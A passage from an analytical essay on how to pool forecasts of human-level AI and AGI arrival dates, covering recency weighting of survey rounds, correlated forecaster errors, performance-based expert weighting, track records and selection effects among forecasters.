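|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

Grace and colleagues report the 2022 forecast for HLMI as 2060, but they also describe it as 37 years away, which would be 2059. The difference is probably due to rounding.

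The plain mean of the four HLMI dates is about 2052, ten years later than the newest answer, because half of the dates come from the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Averaging the waits would be worse, because part of a wait measured in 2016 has already passed. The mean wait is 31 years, which gives about 2058 when counted from December 2026.

Recency weights reduce the influence of old surveys gradually. With a half-life of h years, a survey that is a years old gets the weight

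w = 2^(−a/h)

In December 2026 the surveys are about 10.5, 4.4, 3.2 and 2 years old. With a half-life of two years, their weights are 0.026, 0.218, 0.330 and 0.5, and the weighted mean is about 2047. Other half-lives give different dates.

| Half-life | Share of the December 2024 survey | Weighted mean for HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 82% | 2043 |
| 1 year | 61% | 2045 |
| 2 years | 47% | 2047 |
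| 5 years | 35% | 2050 |
| 10 years | 30% | 2051 |
| No decay | 25% | 2052 |
| Latest survey only | 100% | 2042 |

Going from a six-month half-life to no decay thus moves the HLMI date by nine years. For FAOL, whose survey dates are further apart, the same change moves the weighted mean by about 26 years, from 2103 to 2129. A simple model helps with the choice. Suppose there are two surveys, each with a random error of standard deviation σₙ years, and that the evidence between them moves the right answer by a random amount of standard deviation σ_d. The weight on the older survey that makes the expected squared error smallest is

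w_old = σₙ² ÷ (σ_d² + 2σₙ²)

If the evidence hasn't changed, σ_d is zero and each survey gets half the weight. If each survey has an error of two years and new evidence typically moves the answer by five, the older survey should get 4 ÷ (25 + 8), or about 12%. A survey of more than a thousand people has a fairly small random error, and the HLMI date moved by 12 years and then by 5 between the last three rounds. This favours relying almost entirely on the latest survey. Averaging over time is more useful for small, noisy sources, such as a panel of a dozen people.

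Weighting surveys by a half-life doesn't correct for the age of the latest one, because the formula sets only their relative weights, which depend on the gaps between surveys. If AI Impacts published no more surveys before 2036, the two-year half-life would still give 2047. The summary should therefore state when its evidence was collected, as in "2042, according to researchers asked in December 2024".

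Survey forecasts are best dated from when respondents answered, because the results are often published long afterward. If the latest ESPAI results were dated from their publication in September 2026, they would be treated as three months old, and the two-year half-life would give about 2046 instead of 2047.

Evidence can also go out of date while a survey is still open. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its spring 2026 survey on 20 April, the longest software tasks that an AI model could complete with 80% success took human experts 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, near the end of the survey period, METR added a result for a preview of Anthropic's newer Mythos model, which exceeded 1.5 hours.

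### Recency weights on forecasting platforms

Metaculus does not use a half-life in years. Its published method keeps each participant's latest forecast and numbers them from 1 for the oldest to N for the newest. Forecast number n gets a weight proportional to

w(n) = e^√n

For questions about dates, Metaculus then takes a weighted average of the participants' distributions, which is a linear pool.

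The rule strongly favours recent forecasts. With 2,000 forecasts, the newest 60, or 3%, carry about half the total weight. 80,000 Hours puts the responses to Metaculus's AGI question at nearly 2,000, so a few dozen people can move its date noticeably. The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age, so if nobody revised a forecast for two years, the newest would keep its full advantage.

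Evidence that recency weighting improves accuracy comes mostly from questions with shorter horizons. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) compared prediction markets with polls of forecasters in a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by the Good Judgment Project. More than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll answers. But the polls of teams beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and recalibrated the result. That improvement came from all three adjustments together, so it doesn't measure the gain from recency weighting alone.

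The gain is easy to understand for a question such as whether a government will fall by June, because people who answer in May know nearly everything that people knew in January, as well as what has happened since. Organisers can also test different rates of decay on questions that have resolved. Nobody can run that test for AGI, on which experts have no track record, as Sarma and colleagues point out.

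### What else moves recent forecasts

A newer forecast may reflect better evidence, but it can also reflect what other forecasters have just said, a passing mood, or a change in who is answering. Recent forecasts include possible examples of each.

Kokotajlo and Lifland work together at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Lifland's list gives these medians for AGI, which for recent years the two define as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks:

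| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

According to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus's 25% and 50% dates also moved later by two years in the year to February 2026, to 2029 and 2033. In 2020, its median was 50 years away.

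The later AGI dates from Kokotajlo, Lifland and Metaculus may be largely one piece of evidence rather than three, because Kokotajlo and Lifland build models together and Metaculus participants can read their work. If ten people revise their dates because of the same report, a recency-weighted pool counts that report ten times. The right weight for the group depends on what each member would have concluded alone, which an outsider can seldom tell.

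Some revisions also came from a model and later corrections to it. In December 2024, Lifland moved his median to 2032, partly because early versions of his group's timelines model predicted an earlier arrival than he expected. In July 2025 he moved it from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to that model. By December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had. A pool that gave most of its weight to forecasts from spring 2025 would have included the uncorrected results.

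The direction changed again when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The update defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. New measurements of the length of tasks AI could complete led both forecasters to shorten their estimates of how long that length takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one.

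In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident. According to one reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo's probability of AI surpassing top experts by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%. If so, a small part of his distribution moved later while the overall summary moved earlier.

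The November revision was much larger. All the authors now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. With such a system, a company would prefer to fire its human researchers and rely on AI alone. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's report was their largest single source of evidence.

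It is too early to know whether this revision will last. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, but also thought that many were making updates they should have made months earlier. The newest forecasts should get less weight if they reflect overreaction and more if they reflect a late correction.

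A compiler can show how much the past month's forecasts affect the pooled forecast by calculating it with and without them. If the two results are far apart, readers should see both, because the difference may reflect news that doesn't hold up.

A changing mix of forecasters can create a trend even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose some forecasters always say 2030 and others always say 2060. If the share who say 2030 rises from 30% to 60%, the mean falls from 2051 to 2042 and the median from 2060 to 2030.

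The AI Impacts surveys are partly protected against this. They asked almost identical questions every year, but in 2023 AI Impacts began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues and the original two held similar opinions, so the wider invitation probably didn't cause the drop from 2059 to 2047. Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. If those researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, the 2042 date is too late for the field as a whole.

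Joining different surveys into one series is riskier. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 50% date of around 2040 to 2050, earlier than the 2061 date from AI Impacts' 2016 survey. Adding the Müller and Bostrom result to the start of the AI Impacts series would suggest that researchers became much more sceptical and then less so. The difference is more likely due to Müller and Bostrom's looser definition and different group of respondents. The comparison also shows that older forecasts don't always give later dates.

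### Does the next revision follow from the last?

The HLMI date has moved earlier in every round of ESPAI, but extrapolating from the four surveys gives dates up to a decade apart, depending on where the trend starts. Between 2016 and 2024, the date moved earlier by about 2.2 years per calendar year. Continuing at that rate for two more years gives about 2038. The rate between the 2023 and 2024 surveys gives about 2034, and the rate since 2022 gives about 2028.

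Other parts of the survey don't show the same steady movement. The FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then moved earlier. In subsequent surveys, the predicted dates moved later for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that researchers forecast in 2016, and earlier for three.

Individual forecasters' past revisions are no better suited to extrapolation. Lifland's median fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, or about 7.6 years per calendar year. At that rate, his January 2026 median would have been 2025, a year already past, but it was actually 2035. Kokotajlo's median fell from 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022. If that trend had continued, it would have reached the present by mid-2023. Instead, it stayed at 2027 for two years and then moved to a later year.

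There is also a theoretical objection. A consistent forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing new evidence:

P(A) = E[P(A | new evidence)]

Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance and expects next year's news to be equally likely to raise or lower that figure. If a rise would take it to 55%, a fall must take it to 25%, because the two must average 40%. A forecaster who is sure that next year's figure will be higher should raise today's figure.

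The rule applies to probabilities, but median dates can drift even for a consistent forecaster. The fast forecaster's median wait is always five years, so each uneventful year moves the median date one year later. Uneventful years alone push dates later, so a long run of forecasts that move earlier needs another explanation. New evidence may have repeatedly surprised the group, its membership may have changed, or its members may have been too slow to respond to the evidence.

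If researchers were too slow to update their forecasts, some further movement would be predictable. There is some evidence that they were. 80,000 Hours notes that researchers in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027. A year later they had brought this forward to 2025, but AI could do it by 2024 at the latest. Someone who thinks that researchers still underreact can reasonably expect HLMI before 2042. They should judge this by comparing expired task forecasts with what happened, including for tasks that took longer than expected, because the slope of the HLMI dates can't show how much correction remains.

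### Always about twenty years away

An older criticism is that the predicted dates for AI recede as fast as time passes. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), using 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Over a third placed it between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. Expired predictions showed much the same pattern as those whose dates were still ahead. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the idea that predictors tend to place AI just within their own lifetimes.

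Giving recent forecasts more weight can't correct a habit of always predicting AGI the same number of years ahead. Suppose forecasters in every decade name a year 20 years ahead. Pooling all forecasts since 1960 gives a date that is too early, because many of the predicted years have already passed. Giving nearly all the weight to new forecasts gives a date about 20 years from now, and repeating the exercise in ten years will give a date ten years later.

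The two latest HLMI waits, 24 and 18 years, both fall within Armstrong and Sotala's range, but a fixed habit of looking 20 years ahead doesn't explain how forecasts changed. That habit would have produced the same wait in every survey, whereas the ESPAI wait fell from 45 years to 18 in only eight and a half years. Kokotajlo's wait fell from about 50 years to two and then rose to about five. These forecasters were changing their views of how far away the technology was, whether or not the changes made their forecasts more accurate.

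## Should better sources count for more?

Recency weights favour newer forecasts. An analyst may also want to give more weight to forecasters who know more about AI or have been right before, but research on combining forecasts gives good reasons to treat every source alike.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In 1989 the decision analyst Robert Clemen reviewed about 200 publications in *Combining forecasts: A review and annotated bibliography*. He found that combining forecasts usually improved accuracy, and that a simple average often did as well as more elaborate methods. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. Weighting sources by past accuracy should work at least as well as a simple average, because an analyst who finds the sources equally good can still weight them equally, but in practice it often produces less accurate forecasts.

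Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to errors in the estimated weights. If the best weights are close to equal, using equal weights loses little accuracy, and estimating the weights badly may lose more. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016) point out in *The forecast combination puzzle* that the usual proofs treat the weights as fixed, but estimated weights vary with the data. This makes the combined forecast more variable and can bias it even if every source is unbiased, meaning its errors average zero.

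The mathematics for two unbiased sources is short. Let their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ. With weights w and 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

V = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight for source 1:

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose a sharp source has a typical error of 10 years and a rough source has one of 20. The sharp source should get a weight of (400 − 200ρ) ÷ (500 − 400ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two sources' errors. The table gives the best weights at three correlations, and the typical error in years under several choices of weight.

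| True correlation | Best weights (sharp, rough) | Error with best weights | Error with 80%, 20% | Error with 133%, −33% | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80%, 20% | 8.9 | 8.9 | 14.9 | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 100%, 0% | 10.0 | 10.6 | 11.5 | 13.2 |
| 0.8 | 133%, −33% | 8.9 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 14.3 |

The rough source gets a negative weight because, at a correlation of 0.8, the two sources usually err in the same direction and the rough one errs further. If the sharp source gives 2035 and the rough one gives 2050, both dates are probably too late, and the best combined date is 2030.

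Such weights depend on an accurate estimate of the correlation. An analyst who assumes a correlation of 0.8 when the errors are independent has a typical error of 14.9 years, worse than with equal weights and much worse than with the sharp source alone. Smith and Wallis recommend ignoring correlations when estimating weights. In the table, that means using 80% and 20% throughout, which never adds more than 2.6 years to the typical error.

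The analyst also has to know which source is more accurate. With independent errors, giving 80% to the wrong source raises the typical error to 16.1 years. Measured by average squared error, the 80–20 split beats equal weights only if the analyst's chance of picking the right source is above 75%. If that chance is p, the best weight for the favoured source is 0.2 + 0.6p, so an analyst who is 75% sure would do best to give it 65% rather than 80%.

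Past errors could help identify the better source, but analysts need many of them when the sources are similar, and they have none for AGI dates. Suppose two sources have independent, bell-shaped errors with standard deviations of 10 and about 12.2 years. The best weights are 60% and 40%, and equal weights raise the average squared error by only 4%. An analyst who estimates the weights with the formula above needs about 25 scored forecasts from each source to beat equal weights. With ten sources, and equal weights still raising the error by 4%, the analyst needs more than 200 from each.

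### What 1,000 forecasts are worth

If every prediction counts equally, sources with more predictions get more weight. In AIMultiple's May 2025 total of 8,590 predictions, surveys would get 62% of the weight, Metaculus questions 38% and the 12 prominent individuals 0.14%. These weights would be sensible if everyone made independent errors of about the same size.

Forecasters' errors are not independent, however, because people read the same papers and see the same products. If n forecasters each have an error variance of σ² and the average correlation between their errors is r, the variance of the average forecast's error is

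σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] ÷ n

With n independent forecasters, it would be σ² ÷ n. The correlated group therefore carries as much information as this number of independent forecasters:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

At r = 0.1, ten forecasts are worth about 5, a hundred are worth 9 and 1,000 are worth 10. A million would still be worth only 10, because the number can't exceed 1 ÷ r.

The usual measures of survey precision don't detect error that all the respondents share, because it moves every answer by the same amount. Suppose 1,000 respondents each have a typical error of 20 years, and the correlation between any two respondents' errors (r) is 0.1. The answers will have a standard deviation of about 19 years. An analyst who divides that by the square root of 1,000 will report a margin of 0.6 years, but the true typical error of the average is 6.4 years.

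Repeated respondents are an extreme case of correlation. AIMultiple's double-counted Metaculus members are one example, but the same person can also contribute to several sources with different names. 80,000 Hours identifies Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, as one of the leaders of Samotsvety. A pool that includes Samotsvety, *AI 2027* and Lifland's own median may therefore count his opinion three times.

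Forecasters who have never worked together can still make correlated errors if they discuss their forecasts. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. As Hadshar explains, they spent four months in a four-stage process that rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. The discussion may have improved the forecasts, but a mistaken argument that persuaded many participants would have become a shared error.

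These correlations explain why a large survey should not get far more weight than a small panel. The latest ESPAI round had 1,580 respondents, LEAP's spring 2026 survey had 205 experts and Samotsvety's 2026 forecast came from eight people. One vote per person would give them 88%, 11% and 0.4% of the weight. If individual errors are equally large, errors within each group have a correlation of 0.3 and the groups' errors are independent, the groups carry as much information as 3.3, 3.3 and 2.6 independent forecasters. Their best weights are then 36%, 36% and 28%. With a correlation of 0.1, the weights are 41%, 40% and 19%. Both sets of weights are much closer to equal weights for each group than to one vote per person.

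### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke, whose comparison of pooling rules appeared earlier, developed a way to weight experts without relying on reputation. In his classical model, the experts answer test questions as well as the questions of interest. The analyst knows the test answers, or soon will. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% value, which divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is calibrated, the true values fall into these bins with probabilities pᵢ of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The analyst compares them with the observed shares sᵢ:

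I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

If an expert is calibrated, 2NI for N test questions approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would, by chance, get a result at least as bad as the one observed.

Suppose three experts each answer ten questions, and 2, 4 and 6 of the true values fall outside their respective 5% to 95% ranges. If the misses split evenly between the low and high ends, and the other true values split evenly around the experts' 50% values, the calibration scores are about 0.83, 0.10 and 0.002. The analyst multiplies each calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight, and the others are weighted in proportion to the product of their two scores. The final forecast is the weighted average of the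 experts' probability distributions, called a linear pool.

Critics of the method have mainly questioned whether it predicts well on new questions. In a 2008 comment, Clemen objected that advocates usually tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, which makes any fitted rule look better than it is. When he left questions out and predicted them using weights from the rest, he found no clear advantage over equal weights. Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against his model. Removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight, and the test then scores the combined forecast on that question.

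In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) tested performance weights on 33 studies, using 80% of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score them. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 26 studies on a measure that combined calibration and information. But equal weights were better calibrated, and performance weights scored higher overall because their ranges were much narrower. That trade-off may suit an engineer who needs a usable estimate, but it is less attractive for AGI dates, where overconfidence is the main worry.

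Applying the model to AGI would also require suitable test questions. An analyst could use forecasts of results on AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing AI systems, but the same general trend affects them all. If errors on ten benchmark questions have an average correlation of 0.5, the ten provide only as much information as 1.8 independent questions, but Cooke's calibration test counts them as ten. An expert who happened to expect fast progress could therefore look very well calibrated in a year when progress was fast.

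### Epoch AI's subjective weights

Without a usable test, analysts can fall back on judgement. Epoch AI did so in a literature review of forecasts of AGI or transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The review's most recent inputs date from 2022 and early 2023. Eight staff members weighted five quantitative models by how likely they thought each was to be essentially accurate, and five judgement-based forecasts by how likely they thought the forecasters were to be well calibrated on this problem. Epoch AI rescaled each person's weights to add up to one and averaged them.

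Epoch AI used a linear pool to combine the models and a weighted geometric mean of odds to combine the judgements. Its reasoning matches the earlier distinction between rival models, only one of which may be right, and people who each hold useful information. The pooled median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgements.

The models' forecasts differed so much that the result depended largely on the weights. Ajeya Cotra's biological-anchors model, which estimates how much computation AI needs from comparisons with brains and evolution, gave a 47% chance by 2050. Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors, which treat past AI research as a series of failed attempts, gave 11%. One staff member put 83% of the weight on Cotra's model and another put 14% on it. The first person's weights give about a 41% chance by 2050 and a median in the 2060s, while the second's give about 16% and a median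 well after 2100.

The judgements were closer together, ranging from 40% to 63% by 2050, so the pool would stay within that range under any positive weights. Even so, weights chosen by Epoch AI's staff and weights based on headcount would have favoured opposite sources. The table uses the three group forecasts and a linear pool.

| | By headcount | Equal weights | Epoch AI's weights, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
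| AI Impacts survey, 738 people | 70% | 33% | 11% |
| Metaculus, 314 people | 30% | 33% | 32% |
| Samotsvety, 8 people | 1% | 33% | 56% |
| Pooled chance by 2030 | 17% | 23% | 27% |
| Pooled chance by 2050 | 47% | 54% | 59% |

Epoch AI's staff trusted Samotsvety and Metaculus partly because they knew the two groups' forecasting records. They gave the AI Impacts survey only 8% of the weight across all five judgements. The survey's 50% date has since moved from 2059 to 2042, and Samotsvety's only from 2043 to 2041. This mildly supports the staff's weights, though researchers moving towards Samotsvety's date doesn't show that the date is right.

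Some forecasts on the list also overlapped, and the weights did not correct for this. The models included Cotra's, and the judgements included her personal forecast, which updated that model. Another judgement came from Holden Karnofsky, who drew on several of the models in the review.

### Which groups have been right so far?

Short-term forecasts offer some evidence about who deserves more weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with about 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. If leaders said something would happen in six months, he writes, assuming six to 18 months would have worked pretty well.

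Todd also scored his own forecasts. In March 2025 he had argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he later joined the LEAP panel. The next table combines his figures with LEAP results that the Forecasting Research Institute reported for METR's time horizon (the length of software task that AI completes with 80% success) and the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro.

| Measure | Groups' forecasts | Todd's forecast | Outcome |
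|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Experts 14% | 23% | At least 33% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Most below Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most about 4% | Interval included the outcome | 5.7% |
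| Annualised AI revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $225 billion | $100 billion by July |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, the median expert expected coding accuracy to reach 33% only by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached it in a result that appeared soon after the survey closed. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025. The benchmark's problems change over time, which may explain why the two figures differ. The revenue forecasts are also not quite comparable, because the superforecasters' figure covers OpenAI and Anthropic, while Todd describes his as "frontier revenue".

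Todd says three of his forecasts were within his intervals and two were much too slow. His evidence that most forecasters underestimated benchmark progress is strong, but the ranking of groups is less certain because it is based on few questions from an unusually fast period. Superforecasters also didn't always predict slower progress than experts. They forecast a slightly higher figure for METR's time horizon in 2026, and expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts predicted.

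Company leaders look worse on a site that grades headline predictions as hits or misses. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts and marked four as misses. They included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code. The sample is tiny and limited to headline claims. These results are compatible with Todd's verdict, because the site marks a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd would call it only slightly optimistic. For combining dates, the size of an error matters more than whether it is graded a miss.

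Forecasts from AI safety researchers erred in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress at about 65% of the rate in the project's *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario had predicted a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but progress on that benchmark was surprisingly slow. A later estimate that Todd cites put overall progress at 70–90% of the scenario's rate. However, *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Both the project and Todd were grading their own forecasts.

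How accurate researchers look depends on which milestones the grader selects. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at 32 milestones from the 2016 AI Impacts survey and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. Respondents in December 2024 did much worse on mathematics, with a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although nobody has formally validated the proof. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

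Individual sceptics have mixed records too. *2025 in AI predictions* marks Gary Marcus correct for predicting that, by the end of 2025, no single AI system would complete more than four tasks from a list he had drawn up with Miles Brundage. But Todd recalls that Marcus dismissed Eric Schmidt's forecast of rapid progress in mathematics as "pure fantasy", and that forecast turned out well.

The XPT is an older test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 of the XPT's 172 questions. Four of those asked how AI would do on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks and when it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes of these four a 9.7% probability and experts gave them 24.6%. For the gold medal, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

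An analyst could turn these probabilities into weights with Bayes' rule, but treating the four outcomes as independent would give extreme results. The outcomes favour the experts by factors of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. With equal starting weights, multiplying these factors gives odds of about 65 to 1, or a 98% weight for the experts. But all four outcomes reflect the same surprise about language models. If they count as one typical observation, the odds are only 2.8 to 1, which gives the experts 74%.

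The tournament's climate questions also cast doubt on the experts' advantage. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the scored questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

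Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between those groups of participants. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, whereas the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

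### Does accuracy on benchmarks carry over to AGI dates?

The best direct evidence comes from a survey of 421 people who forecast AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI found that their median forecasts were close to the outcome on several benchmarks. On FrontierMath, for example, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters were much less accurate about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

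Epoch AI then compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The 2030 group made more aggressive benchmark forecasts. The later group's forecasts scored slightly better on average (+0.059 against −0.014), but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). A year of benchmark results therefore gave almost no reason to prefer either group's HLMI dates.

An AGI date depends on how soon AI will master the benchmarks and how long it will then take to do the rest of human work. Suppose forecasters' errors on these two estimates are independent, with standard deviations of 2 years for the first and 15 years for the second. Benchmark errors then account for only 4 ÷ (4 + 225), or under 2%, of the variance in AGI-date errors. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, as people whose timelines differ largely because they disagree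 about how much benchmarks reveal.

The XPT's results on existential risk, another long-term question, are a similar reason for caution. Participants' accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. AGI dates might be different, but nobody can check until more forecasts resolve.

Weighting forecasters by their accuracy on benchmarks could make a pooled AGI date later, even if the extra weight went to experts for correctly predicting faster benchmark progress than superforecasters did. LEAP's experts gave a median AGI date of 2050, three years later than its superforecasters.

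Past scores can also penalise people for views they have already changed. An analyst who moves these people's dates earlier because they used to underestimate progress may be correcting an error they no longer make. Todd says he was unsure whether the faster trend after 2024 would last and misjudged how benchmark scores grow, but that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average impact that LEAP's superforecasters expected from AI by 2040 rose by 0.39 on a ten-level scale of technological importance, compared with 0.20 for its experts.

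A forecaster's bad record does deserve some consideration when the failed predictions were part of the reasoning behind their AGI date. If someone expects AGI in 2060 because they think AI won't solve research-level mathematics before 2050, and AI solves it in 2026, they no longer have that reason for the date. The analyst should then ask for a new forecast, because giving the old one less weight would still leave an outdated date in the pool.

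### Incentives and selection

Leaders of AI companies have first-hand knowledge of unreleased systems, but there are obvious reasons to suspect them of bias. They need to raise money, and 80,000 Hours notes that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to run AI companies. Not all their incentives favour early dates, though, because saying that AGI is close may invite regulation.

Vague definitions can make leaders' forecasts hard to score. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's term "powerful AI", which the company has summarised as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It is not entirely clear whether that description refers to the start of a range of capabilities or a point further along. People could therefore disagree in 2027 about whether Anthropic was right, even if they agree on what its systems can do.

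Safety researchers may have similar biases. People who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to enter the field, and early dates make the work look urgent to donors. Epoch AI describes people like the typical respondent to the 2025 survey as fairly common in the AI safety community. Half the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from it above 10%. But some safety researchers have spent years studying timelines, and the AI Futures Project publishes its models and grades its predictions.

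Academics have less money at stake in AGI, but they aren't a neutral sample either. Some have built careers on methods that larger AI models could make obsolete, while others may hope that excitement about AI will attract grants. Only 17% of those invited answered the 2022 AI Impacts survey, and they may differ from those who didn't. As 80,000 Hours notes, expertise in one type of algorithm doesn't make someone good at judging trends across the field.

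Forecasters earn their reputations on questions that resolve soon. Predicting little change works well on many of these questions, as the XPT's simple algorithms showed, but it can fail badly when a technology moves quickly. A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050 won't help or hurt a forecaster's reputation for decades. Metaculus and Samotsvety also attract people who are unusually interested in AI, while the XPT superforecasters knew less about it and made predictions about the computing power used for training that have already proved wrong.

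Selection can distort several groups at once. Suppose 100 of 1,000 researchers expect AGI soon, and half of them leave academia for AI companies or safety organisations. A tenth of the other 900 also leave. Now 36% of the 140 leavers expect AGI soon, compared with 6% of the 860 who stay. The original share was 10%, and nobody has changed their mind or learned anything new. An analyst who discounts only the leavers for selection will still be using a share from the stayers that is too low.

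Profession may have only a modest effect on forecasts among people on the same panel. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP, it found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals, so giving each profession one vote would mostly count the same opinion four times. LEAP's median expert did, however, expect significantly less progress than the leaders of frontier AI companies. Together, these findings suggest that working in industry doesn't by itself explain the leaders' views, although the panel may attract people with similar outlooks.

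An analyst who knows a forecaster's incentives has a reason to check the forecast, but can't tell from them how much to adjust it. Subtracting five years from academics' dates or adding five to company leaders' would only replace a possible bias with the analyst's guess about its size.

### Weights an analyst can defend

The calculations above support giving one vote to each reasonably independent group. People or teams that share members, models or most of their evidence belong in the same group, however many forecasts they have published. An analyst can pool one current forecast from each person in a group.

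Modest extra weight is reasonable if a group has done better on relevant questions or has evidence that the others lack. In the earlier example, with errors of 10 and 20 years, giving one source twice the weight of the other is best only if the analyst is about 78% sure that it is the more accurate one. Track records on AGI seldom justify that much confidence, so double weight is a rough ceiling. Analysts should also choose the weights before seeing the pooled date, since they could otherwise keep adjusting them until the date looked right.

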